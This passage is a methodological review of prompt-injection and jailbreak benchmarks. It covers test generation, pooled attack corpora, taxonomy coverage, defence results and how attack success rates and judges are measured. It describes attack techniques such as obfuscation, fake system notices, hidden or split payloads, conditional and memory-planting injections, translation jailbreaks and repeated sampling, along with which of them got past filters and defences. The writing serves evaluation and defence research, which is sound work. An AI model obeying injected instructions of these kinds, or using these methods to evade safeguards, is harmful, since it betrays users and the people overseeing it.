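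Any mistake in an inherited label is also repeated 912 times. Hossain and colleagues measured agreement among the six models with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Overall kappa was 0.053, although individual categories ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. They attribute the low overall figure to the large number of categories and a conservative calculation method.

They also had two experts label 300 of the prompts. The experts agreed on 72.6% of them, and the models' majority label matched the experts' label on 71.1% of those. The match was 100% for keylogging and 0% for attacks through USB devices, even though the experts agreed on 97.2% of the USB prompts. These extremes probably reflect the copying. If most of the USB prompts came from one or two seeds, one or two wrong labels would be enough to make every prompt's label wrong.

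Hossain and colleagues check the prompts themselves by scoring each one on how closely it keeps the meaning of its seed and how harmful a classifier rates it. The score is highest for prompts that keep most of the meaning without being overtly harmful, and it penalises near-copies of the seed. They kept the 24,220 best prompts, about 21% of the total, and used them to train models that write further jailbreaks.

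This check can remove prompts that have lost the original request, but it can't show that the rest work, because the score doesn't take any target system's response into account. In the sample of 500, every category had a success rate of at least 97%, while the average score ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. The four backdoor prompts had the lowest average score, and all of them succeeded. Hossain and colleagues take this as evidence that their score captures stealth, which a success rate misses. They may be right, but selecting prompts by the score would also discard attacks that work.

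*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026), a much smaller collection, avoids some of these problems. It starts from a taxonomy of ten kinds of prompt injection in three groups (syntactic, contextual, and semantic or social) and has 25 handwritten prompts of each kind, 250 in total. Wang tested the prompts against a simulated email assistant with no filter and with three progressively stricter ones. The table gives the share of prompts that passed the weakest and the strictest filter.

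| Kind of injection | Keyword filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 84% | 76% |
| Splitting the instruction into parts | 64% | 52% |
| Flattery or promised rewards | 64% | 48% |
| Emotional appeals | 56% | 44% |
| False signals that the task is finished | 52% | 32% |
| Threats | 48% | 32% |
| Fictional framing | 64% | 28% |
| Direct override | 36% | 24% |
| Wrapping in data or code | 24% | 16% |
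| Role-play | 68% | 12% |

The handwritten prompts are more varied than a grid, but "success" means only that a prompt got past the filter. There was no language model behind the filter to follow or ignore the instruction, so without a filter every category scores 100% by definition. Wang acknowledges that the system is a rule-based simulation. Its results describe one set of filtering rules and don't show that flattery works better than threats on real models.

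Each category is also so small that one prompt moves its rate by 4 percentage points. The rate for obfuscation rises from 72% under the middle filter to 76% under the strictest, a difference of one prompt. The rate shouldn't rise if, as Wang describes it, the strictest filter keeps all the checks of the middle one and adds more.

The paper's most striking figure is a 97.6% success rate for obfuscation combined with an emotional appeal. It comes from a formula:

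0.76 + 0.44 − (0.76 × 0.44) + bonus = 0.976

The first three terms give 0.866, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts gets through. The bonus, about 0.11, is an assumed extra for attacks that complement each other. But a combined prompt goes through the filter once, with both kinds of text in it. If the filter could catch either part independently, the chance of passing would be 0.76 × 0.44, or about 33%. The obfuscation might also hide the emotional appeal from the filter, so 33% could be too low. Wang would have to write and run the combined prompts to measure the actual rate.

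### Rewriting existing cases to fit requested labels

If a benchmark lacks a certain kind of attack, its makers can alter the attacks they have. Chang and colleagues built a generator that takes as input a test case, its current labels on their nine dimensions, and the desired labels.

For example, the instruction in the soup email is unconditional, because the assistant is supposed to praise the soup whatever the user says. A request for a conditional version might produce an email that tells the assistant to praise the soup only if the user asks what to order. The caterer, the assistant and the rest of the message would stay the same.

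Before changing anything, the generator checks whether the request is possible. For example, it doesn't attempt a memory attack on an assistant without long-term memory. If the request is possible, a language model makes the smallest edits it can, using the taxonomy's definitions and decision rules. It may edit the user's task as well as the attack if the requested label depends on how the two are related. An ordinary program handles encoding. For hidden text, the generator writes instructions for placing the text but doesn't build the page or email.

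Chang and colleagues tried this on all 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, each paired with one randomly chosen attack. They asked for rewritten attacks that fit three labels at once. Each attack had to be conditional, stay on the user's topic, and change only the content of the agent's actions or answer, not its choice of tools. They picked these labels because none required changing the agent's memory, the sources it trusted or how the attack reached it. The automatic pipeline that labels existing benchmarks then labelled the rewritten cases. It accepted 35 of the 40 on the first attempt and the other five within three.

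The generator and the checker work from the same definitions and rules, so a 100% acceptance rate mainly shows that a language model can write cases that satisfy those rules as the checker applies them. This is useful to know, because vague definitions would have made such cases hard to write. But if the generator and the checker misapply a rule in the same way, the case still passes. Repeated attempts slightly increase the risk of accepting a bad case, because each one gives the checker another chance to make a mistake.

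The risk is real because two of the three requested labels, topic and effect on tools, were among the harder ones for the pipeline to assign. In one published error, the user had asked an agent to pay a bill, and the attack told it to make an unrelated transfer that would reveal the user's music subscription. The labelling model marked the attack as on-topic because both tasks involved a payment, but the human label was off-topic. The same mistake on a rewritten case would cause the pipeline to accept an off-topic attack as on-topic.

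Chang and colleagues compared the pipeline with human labels on 1,049 cases, but none of those cases were written to satisfy the pipeline. It may be less accurate on cases that a generator wrote to satisfy the pipeline's rules.

Running the rewritten cases gave more independent evidence. Some succeeded against an agent that had resisted all 40 originals, which shows that those attacks work but doesn't confirm their labels. Chang and colleagues also caution that an original and its variant can differ in the user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success, so the three labels may not have caused the change in outcome. A better check on the labels would be for two people to label the 40 variants without knowing which labels the generator had been asked for.

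### Pooling and relabelling public datasets

The remaining route is to combine existing attacks. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed public prompt-injection datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026. They kept the twenty that anyone could download, that were labelled in some way and that had an MIT licence, which permits redistribution. They converted the datasets to one record format, noted each record's source and removed exact duplicates. The resulting dataset, PICorpus, contains 444,498 distinct attack instructions.

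The licence rule makes the corpus easy to share, but it also means that attacks were selected partly on legal terms. Damianakis and Psounis also note that English is overrepresented in PICorpus and that its indirect injections are skewed towards email assistants. Some of the largest collections aren't public, such as the logs of Gandalf, an online game by the security company Lakera in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Those logs contain over 40 million submissions.

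Removing exact duplicates deletes only records with identical text. If two datasets contain the line about the tomato soup word for word, PICorpus keeps one copy. If one version says "tomato soup" and the other says "the tomato soup", both stay. Competitions produce many such near-duplicates because contestants resubmit the same message with small changes. Chang and colleagues count 208,095 unique submissions in LLMail-Inject alone. Damianakis and Psounis analysed that competition separately from the benchmarks because its near-duplicates would have dominated their frequency counts.

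Deleting near-duplicates too would have required deciding how similar two attacks must be to count as duplicates. That is hard to judge, because a one-word change can be a typo correction or the reason an attack finally worked.

Separating the template from the request deals with a different kind of repetition, in which records aren't duplicates but use the same technique. For example, one record might follow the fake system notice with an order to praise the soup, and another might follow the same notice with an order to praise the bread. Damianakis and Psounis split such records, where the text allows it, into a reusable template (the notice) and a payload (the words that state what the attacker wants), so these two records share one template. Without this step, if a benchmark put a hundred requests into one template, any tally of techniques would count that template a hundred times.

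When a harmful request is part of a story's plot, there may be no point at which the template stops and the request starts. Grids are easier to handle if each prompt is stored with its seed and strategy. Hossain and colleagues do this, so anyone can group their 114,000 prompts by either one.

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 8,663 templates in PICorpus, about 2% of its records, with their own taxonomy. The other records have only the labels from their original datasets, which range from "attack" or "not attack" to free descriptions of the technique. Comparing techniques across sources therefore requires using these templates or labelling more records.

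JailbreakDB is a similar project for jailbreaks. Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models*, built it by merging and deduplicating text from 14 sources. The corpus has 445,752 unique jailbreak records and 1,094,122 benign prompts. Each entry includes a system prompt and a user prompt, with simple labels for whether it is a jailbreak, its source and its tactic. The benign prompts, about 71% of the entries, are useful for checking whether a filter also blocks ordinary requests, since a filter that blocked everything would catch every jailbreak.

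PICorpus and JailbreakDB report almost the same number of attacks, but PICorpus counts attack instructions, while JailbreakDB counts pairs of a system prompt and a user prompt. One jailbreak message used under two different system prompts can make two unique pairs, so JailbreakDB may contain fewer than 445,752 distinct jailbreak messages.

Neither corpus can produce a success rate by itself. Damianakis and Psounis say that PICorpus doesn't replace the original benchmarks, which should still be used to run evaluations. An order to praise the soup, once removed from its email, has no user's task to interfere with, no assistant to carry it out and no judge to decide whether it worked. To use it, a tester would have to put it back into a setting and choose systems, tasks and checks, just as someone building a benchmark from scratch would.

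## How much of the range of attacks do the benchmarks cover?

A benchmark covers a category of attack if at least one of its test cases belongs to that category. For instance, the caterer's line in the soup email appears on the screen, so the email covers "visible to the user" but not "hidden".

Benchmarks can cover every category and still leave gaps, because each attack has several properties at once. Suppose one benchmark contains only hidden instructions that ask for a single action, and another contains only visible instructions that plant a lasting rule in the assistant's memory. Together they cover the categories "hidden" and "modifies the agent", but neither includes a hidden instruction that plants a lasting rule. That combination could be worse than either attack, since the user can't see the instruction and the rule may stay in effect for months.

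Counting combinations of mechanisms requires a taxonomy that allows several labels per attack. MLCommons' benchmark gives each attack only one label, so its labels can show which mechanisms it tests but not which combinations of them.

### Counting the pairs

Chang and colleagues counted pairs of properties in nine benchmarks of indirect injection, using their nine dimensions with two categories each. There are 36 ways to choose two dimensions out of nine, and each pair of dimensions allows four combinations of categories:

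(9 × 8 ÷ 2) × 4 = 144

The nine benchmarks together left 19 (13.2%) of the 144 combinations untested. Most of the untested combinations involve categories that take extra work to build or need a more capable target system, such as hidden text, split payloads, conditions and changes to memory. Each dimension has two categories, and one of them, generally the rarer, is of this kind, so these categories form 36 combinations among themselves. The benchmarks left 15 of those 36 untested (41.7%), but only 4 of the other 108 (3.7%).

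Most of the benchmarks concentrate on attacks with a single visible, readable payload that has no trigger condition and doesn't change the agent's memory. The rarer categories come mainly from benchmarks built to study them. For example, StepJack splits attacks across several pieces of content, and Trojan Hippo plants instructions in memory that take effect when a related request arrives. Each of these benchmarks varies little else, so as a group they can cover two rare categories without including any attack that combines them.

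The figure of 19 is approximate. Chang and colleagues chose the nine benchmarks for variety, and other benchmarks might cover some of the missing combinations. They also labelled the four scenarios of the LLMail-Inject competition instead of its submissions, so the count may miss properties that individual contestants added. But it may also overstate coverage, because a combination counts as covered even if it has only one test case, which is too few to test it well.

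Categories that are rare in benchmarks occur in attacks on real products. Chang and colleagues also labelled six publicly documented attacks. Two were conditional, one used hidden text, one split its payload across web pages and one changed the assistant's memory. Chang and colleagues chose the six for their variety, so the sample doesn't show how common each category is.

### Why a large benchmark can have narrow coverage

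Each test case has a category on all nine dimensions, so it covers 36 of the 144 combinations. If all the combinations were feasible, six well-chosen cases could cover all 144, whereas ten thousand cases with identical labels would cover only 36.

A benchmark of six cases is too small to use, because its success rate would be nearly meaningless. Adding cases of the same kind makes the measured rate for that kind of attack more precise, but doesn't extend the benchmark's coverage.

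Damianakis and Psounis labelled each benchmark's templates and counted how many of PIAtlas's six classes appeared in at least 5% of them. Agent Security Bench (ASB), which tests agents that use tools, covers two classes with 2,000 templates, made by combining five wordings with 400 tool names. AgentDojo covers four classes with 36 templates, and a set from early research on indirect injection covers all six with only 20.

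Four agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences, including ASB and AgentDojo, have no templates with scenario framing. A defence could therefore get a perfect score on all four without being tested on a role-play like the food critic in the soup email.

Counting attack names can also overstate variety, because the same technique may appear under several names. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, extracted attacks from 932 security papers and found one automated search method, GCG, under 29 different names.

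### What benchmarks contain and what attackers tried

LLMail-Inject gives some idea of how people attack a defended system when they can adapt to it. Contestants tried to make a simulated assistant misuse its email tool. The defences included classifiers that screened the text, marking of untrusted content, a detector for departures from the user's task, and a language-model judge. Of 148,514 distinct submissions, 2,027 (1.4%) achieved their objective.

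Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,000 templates from the competition with 4,663 from thirteen benchmarks. The table gives the share of templates in each class, corrected using the first author's labels, with 95% intervals. A template can belong to several classes.

| Class | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99.2% (97.8–100) | 99.3% (97.3–100) |
| Structural spoofing | 33.8% (30.9–36.2) | 75.6% (73.9–77.4) |
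| Obfuscation | 4.6% (2.1–6.6) | 63.2% (57.9–67.7) |
| Social engineering | 27.5% (24.6–29.6) | 59.3% (53.9–64.0) |
| Scenario framing | 13.1% (11.2–14.7) | 5.3% (3.2–8.1) |
| Output coercion | 7.9% (6.1–9.5) | 12.6% (8.8–16.6) |

Obfuscation differs the most, by 58.6 percentage points. This makes sense if contestants were trying to get past classifiers, which often recognise attacks only in plain English. Structural spoofing, such as a fake system notice, was also more than twice as common in the competition.

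The intervals account for labelling errors but not for the choice of benchmarks, which considerably affects the gap in social engineering. ASB supplies 43% of the benchmark templates, and almost none of its templates use social engineering. Leaving it out raises the benchmarks' share of social engineering from 29.5% to about 52% on the uncorrected labels, against 66.6% in the competition, which shrinks the gap from 37 points to 15. The other two gaps remain large without ASB. Obfuscation then appears in about 9% of benchmark templates, against 69% in the competition, and structural spoofing in about 32%, against 76%.

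The competition shares describe what contestants tried, which may differ from what worked. The sample favours submissions that got the assistant to act, and it draws on only about the first half of the submissions from the competition's first phase.

Disclosed attacks on real products show yet another mix of mechanisms. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen from 2024 to 2026. All of them used instruction manipulation and five used structural spoofing, but only one used obfuscation (two if documented variants count). Much of the ingenuity was in how the attacks were delivered, such as by placing an instruction in a comment that a web page doesn't display. Thirteen incidents are too few to establish how common each mechanism is, but they are a reason not to treat the competition's mix as typical of real attacks.

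Damianakis and Psounis recommend that a benchmark include several distinct templates for every class of attack, with extra ones for the neglected classes, and a separate set of attacks from people or programs that adapt to a defence. This seems sensible when nobody knows the right mix of attacks. If the benchmark also reports a success rate for each class, readers can weight the classes to suit their own system.

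The comparison with LLMail-Inject shows that people chose different mechanisms when they could adapt to a defence. It doesn't show how much more often adaptive attacks succeed, because the two sets of templates weren't run against the same system. Damianakis and Psounis describe a preliminary experiment that comes closer to measuring this. A program guided by their taxonomy repeatedly revised AgentDojo's injections against recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They say it succeeded at least once on a high share of the tasks, though they haven't given the rates, and that fixed injections understate how exposed these models are. Some of the program's advantage may come from knowing the user's task and having repeated attempts.

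### Does better coverage reveal real weaknesses?

An untested combination matters little if systems handle it as well as those already tested. Chang and colleagues looked for a difference by running their 40 original AgentDojo cases and the 40 rewritten variants, which were conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content.

GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all 40 originals, with or without an added defence. The variants had more success:

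| Added defence | How it works | Successes out of 40 variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7 (17.5%) |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from the reading of untrusted text, and restricts tool calls | 1 (2.5%) |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's task masked, and compares its behaviour | 8 (20%) |
| DeBERTa detector | Uses a small classifier to detect injections | 3 (7.5%) |
| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to find and remove injected text | 3 (7.5%) |

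Meta SecAlign-70B, a separate model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, also went from no failures on the originals to seven on the variants.

A plausible explanation for MELON's result is that it masks the user's request. An injection that takes effect only when the user asks about a certain subject may then do nothing, so the comparison gives no sign of an attack. Chang and colleagues mention this weakness when they explain why conditionality needs its own dimension. A benchmark with no conditional attacks couldn't have revealed the weakness.

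The defences also differed in how many user tasks they let the agent complete. On the variants, it completed 90% with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa detector and only 27.5% with CaMeL, so CaMeL's low attack success rate (ASR) came with a large loss of usefulness.

These numbers are small and come from a single run. A 95% interval for seven successes in 40 is roughly 7% to 33%, and MELON and no defence differ by one case. The results aren't enough to rank the defences, except perhaps to conclude that CaMeL lets through fewer attacks than MELON.

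The choice of model is another problem. Chang and colleagues picked Luna partly for its low cost and partly for its ASR of 0% on the originals. That ASR could only stay the same or rise on a second set of cases, so some of the increase could be due to this selection. This is less of a worry because the ASR also rose for two older models without an added defence, from 5% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% for GPT-4o mini.

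The variants may also have been easier attacks for reasons unrelated to coverage. Adding a misleading sentence to an answer is a smaller request than emailing somebody's files to a stranger, and a model might be less likely to refuse it. The rewriting sometimes changed the attacker's goal in this way, which is one reason the three properties may not explain the increase. The experiment also didn't directly test the 19 missing pairs, but it does show that a perfect score on one set of AgentDojo cases can fail to carry over to another set in the same environment.

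### Coverage depends on the taxonomy

Iyer and colleagues measured coverage with a different scheme, a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets are the model's safety training, its tools, private information, and the availability of the service. The techniques are defined by the kind of defence the attack gets around. HarmBench, AgentDojo and InjecAgent (another benchmark of indirect injection) together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench covers four, and the two agent benchmarks both cover the other two.

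The same three benchmarks cover about 80% of the attacks if we weight each cell by its number of entries in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, because the covered cells contain most of the attacks that researchers have studied.

Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, because using the higher one means treating research attention as a measure of danger. The criticism is fair, but counting all cells equally is also arbitrary. One covered cell has 125 of the taxonomy's 507 entries, while another, where injected text makes an agent leak information, has none, even though two of the benchmarks test it. Neither percentage estimates how likely a real attack is to resemble something in the benchmarks.

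The empty cells are more informative than the percentage. None of these three benchmarks, or the three others that Iyer and colleagues checked, tests attacks on availability, which make a model slow or expensive to run. One published attack of this kind made a model process 46 times as many tokens. A test of harmful content such as HarmBench can reasonably leave these attacks out, but a company that pays per token would want to know that nobody had tested for them.

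All these figures measure coverage of a taxonomy, so a benchmark could fill every cell and still not test unknown kinds of attack. A taxonomy can go slightly beyond the published research, but only to attacks that somebody has thought of. For example, 106 of Iyer and colleagues' 507 entries describe attacks that none of the papers they collected mentioned, such as instructions in a calendar invitation. Chang and colleagues don't claim that their nine dimensions are exhaustive, and suggest that attacks through images or audio, or attacks that spread between agents, might require new ones.

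Coverage figures are still useful because they show readers a benchmark's known omissions. Suppose a company reports that its email assistant resisted 97% of 2,000 injections. A customer might assume they included attacks on the assistant's memory. If the company also says that none did, the customer knows to ask for another test. Chang and colleagues want benchmark makers to publish this information routinely, including which categories they left out deliberately and why.

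Benchmark makers may treat the taxonomy as a checklist and add one weak template to each empty cell. Publishing the number of distinct templates and the success rate for each cell would make this easier to spot, although a low success rate could mean either weak attacks or a well-defended target system.

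## What does an attack success rate measure?

Researchers use "attack success rate" (ASR) for both the share of responses that are successful attacks and the share of requests that produce at least one. Suppose a tester sends ten harmful requests to a chatbot, five times each, and the judge counts six of the 50 responses, spread across four requests, as successful attacks. The ASR is 12% if the tester counts responses and 40% if the tester counts requests. Maple and colleagues count responses in MLCommons' benchmark, while many papers on new jailbreaks count requests. Counting requests is closer to what an attacker cares about, because somebody who wants a fake parking notice needs only one good response.

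Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the rate per request in a form equivalent to this:

ASR(*J*, *K*) = (1/*n*) × Σ max *J*(*q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢₜ)

*n* is the number of requests, *q*ᵢ is the *i*th request in its plain form, and *y*ᵢₜ is the target system's response on attempt *t* at that request. The judge *J* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The maximum is taken over all attempts at a request, up to the attempt budget *K*, so it is 1 if any attempt succeeded.

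### Attempt budgets

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are also independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. The chance rises only because the attacker makes more attempts with the same attack.

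Real attempts often aren't independent. Repeating a prompt gains nothing if the tester has set the model to always give its most likely answer. If the attacker revises each prompt based on the last refusal, later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

The formula can also mislead when attempts are independent, because requests differ in difficulty. If each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 60 will have succeeded after 90 attempts at each. If instead one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average chance is still 1%, but the ASR stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

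Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a milder version of this. They sent 100 requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings, and drew 49 responses per request under each setting. Some settings had a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The ASR for a single response stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. The chance of success fell for many requests, but for others it went from practically zero to slight, and even a slight chance per response makes at least one success in 49 much more likely. A reader couldn't have predicted this rise from the single-response ASR alone.

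### Judges

The simplest judge checks for refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that", and counts any response without one as a success. This is easy to reproduce, but a response can avoid refusing and still be useless. Moderation classifiers detect harmful language, so they can flag an offensive response that doesn't answer the request and miss a harmful answer that is worded politely.

Other judges compare the response with the request. HarmBench uses a language model trained specifically to recognise whether a response carries out a stated harmful behaviour. JailbreakBench asks a general-purpose model for a single verdict. A rubric breaks that verdict into smaller questions, as Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, do. Their judge model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. After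 rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, they calculate

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. In terms of the original ratings *s* and *c*, this is (1 − refused) × (*s* + *c* − 2)/8. The table applies it to four invented responses to the parking-notice request.

| Response | Refusal keywords | Specific | Convincing | StrongREJECT score |
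|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | Failure | – | – | 0 |
| Agrees cheerfully, then writes nothing of use | Success | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives an amount and a place to pay, but in the voice of a pirate | Success | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Writes a complete and plausible notice | Success | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The keyword list classifies the last three responses the same way. The score separates them, but a tester who wants an ASR still has to choose a threshold. If success means a score above 0.5, the pirate's notice narrowly fails. If a judge had rated it slightly more convincing, at 3, its score would be 0.625 and it would count as a success.

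To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 60 requests. The responses came from 17 jailbreaks and four models, one of which had no safety training left. They took the median rating for each response and compared it with the scores of nine automated judges, including these five:

| Judge | Average bias | Average error | Agreement on the ranking of jailbreaks |
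|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

Bias and error are on the 0-to-1 scale, and the last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order as the human ratings. Keywords exaggerated success, and their correlation is also negative, so the jailbreaks they ranked highest tended to be the ones that people ranked low.

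Souly and colleagues explain this by saying that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse. They tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a claimed ASR of 43% against GPT-4. The responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and a keyword judge can't distinguish such responses from real help.

The comparison somewhat favours StrongREJECT, because the paper bases both its rubric and the human test on usefulness to an attacker. Someone worried about a chatbot producing hateful text might reasonably use another definition of success, since such text does harm even if it doesn't help anyone do anything.

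*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides a more independent check. Mu ran six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses and gave five of them the same underlying language model, so that differences between those five would come from their methods. The sixth, HarmBench's classifier, is itself a trained model and needed no other. On the larger set, of 400 responses, StrongREJECT's rubric agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed most often, at 92.3%.

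JADES and that set of responses come from the same team, which may have helped JADES. But JADES also came first on the other set, which a different team built. StrongREJECT came second on both.

Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. In the smaller set, people had labelled only 73 of 330 responses as successes, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's single verdict was right 85.5% of the time. Mu's percentages imply that it labelled 85 responses as successes and that people agreed on 55 of them. It therefore counted 30 failures as successes and missed 18 real successes. Yet its ASR would have been 26%, against a true 22%, because most of these errors cancelled out. In a batch with no real successes, the false positives would not be offset, and the same judge would report an ASR of about 12%.

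Human labels are only an approximate standard. Three people labelled each response in Mu's larger set as failed, partly successful or successful, and their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. Some of the judges' apparent errors are probably cases where reasonable people would disagree. Both sets are entirely in English, so they are of little use for assessing attacks that use translation.

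### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues examined how much the choice of judge and budget affects a typical comparison. They tested eight jailbreaks with 50 AdvBench requests on three small open models: Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, both from 2023, and the newer Qwen3 8B.

They used three judges. One looked for refusal keywords. Another was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the StrongREJECT rubric and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. The table averages the results over the three models, so each rate covers 150 cases.

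| Attack | Final responses per request | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by another model (PAIR) | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Layered fiction (DeepInception) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient search (GCG) | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
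| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful example dialogues | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translating requests into low-resource languages (those with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic) is the best attack according to the keyword judge and the worst according to the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 translated responses from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected. In 31 of them, Vicuna had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. These mangled restatements contain no refusal, so the keyword judge counts them as successes.

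The rubric isn't always the strictest of the three judges. For layered fiction, it found 56 successes in 150, while the classifier found none. Without human labels for these responses, we can't tell which judge was wrong. The judges may also have used different definitions of success.

The rubric's results are also somewhat suspect. Persuasion on Vicuna averaged a perfect 1.0 across all 50 requests. Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the responses, and each request received the best score from five responses. Qwen3-30B also guided the PAIR attack. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and haven't checked how accurately the model judges responses. Souly and colleagues validated the rubric with a different model, so their results don't necessarily apply to Qwen3-30B.

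The attacks also had unequal budgets. Repeated rewriting could get up to 25 responses from the target model per request, through five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while layered fiction got one. With these budgets, rewriting scored 64% on Vicuna under the rubric and layered fiction scored 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and allowed layered fiction five responses. Rewriting fell to 16% and layered fiction rose to 66%, reversing the ranking.

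The reversal shows that the original ranking depended on the set-up. It doesn't show that the number of responses caused the change, because rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its attempts. Rewriting also uses extra model calls to rewrite and check prompts, so five responses from it may take more computation than five from the other attack.

The layered fiction result also shows the limits of the formula for repeated attempts. If every request had the same 32% chance of success, five independent attempts would have broken about 85% of them. The actual figure was 66%. Some requests being much harder than others would produce such a gap, though chance could account for part of it.

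In a further experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack, 100 times, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. In the main test, a single response to each plain request had produced an ASR of zero under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric.

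The keyword figure means only that every request drew at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text sprinkled with words from the request. The rubric's 50% is more worrying, but repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of failed responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* attempts is

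1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*

With an error rate of 1% and 50 attempts, the ASR would be 39.5% even if no attempt really succeeded. With 100 attempts, an error rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce the 50% ASR measured with the rubric.

Some evidence suggests that the successes were real. In a manual review, one of the researchers put the ASR at about 42% and largely agreed with the successes identified using the rubric. The reviewer used no written criteria, so this is only an informal check. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out.

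The study used 50 requests and older or small models, and the researchers didn't repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary. The rates are therefore a poor guide to which attack is best, and we can't infer from them how current commercial systems would perform. The study is much stronger evidence that a published ranking can depend on its judge, because the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

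### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues compare ASRs with survival rates in medicine. If 65% of patients survive for two years on a new drug and 40% survive for three years on the old one, the figures don't show that the new drug is better. Both may be accurate, but they measure survival over different periods. Studying more patients would narrow the error margins but wouldn't make the figures comparable.

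In their account, an ASR estimates the chance that an attack of a certain kind achieves its goal. Defining that chance requires a criterion of success, a population of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including the number of attempts. Two ASRs support a conclusion about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if they meet two conditions. The chances they estimate must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the ASRs must measure them accurately (measurement validity).

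An attack success rate can be precise and still not measure safety. To take the paper's example, a tester could define an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and count those responses without error.

Their main example of incoherence is a paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies a model's sampling settings. The paper reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. But the new attack drew 392 responses for each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG produced a single response at the end of its search. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

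The new attack might still be the better choice if sampling 392 responses takes less compute than the 500 steps GCG had run on each request. This is a reasonable defense of the original comparison, but it is an argument about compute, and supporting it would require measuring how much each attack uses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test could judge responses to 392 of the prompts that GCG had generated during its run.

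They also tested the simplest alternative to a jailbreak, which is to repeat the plain request. They took the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaks, and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and the high temperature probably produces odd responses that are hard to judge. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works within 50 attempts should show that it succeeds more often than making the plain request 50 times.

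Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful, which is a problem of validity. One is a question about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI's policy prohibited political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and judged that answering one would clearly violate it, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A high ASR on such requests may only mean that the model answers ordinary questions.

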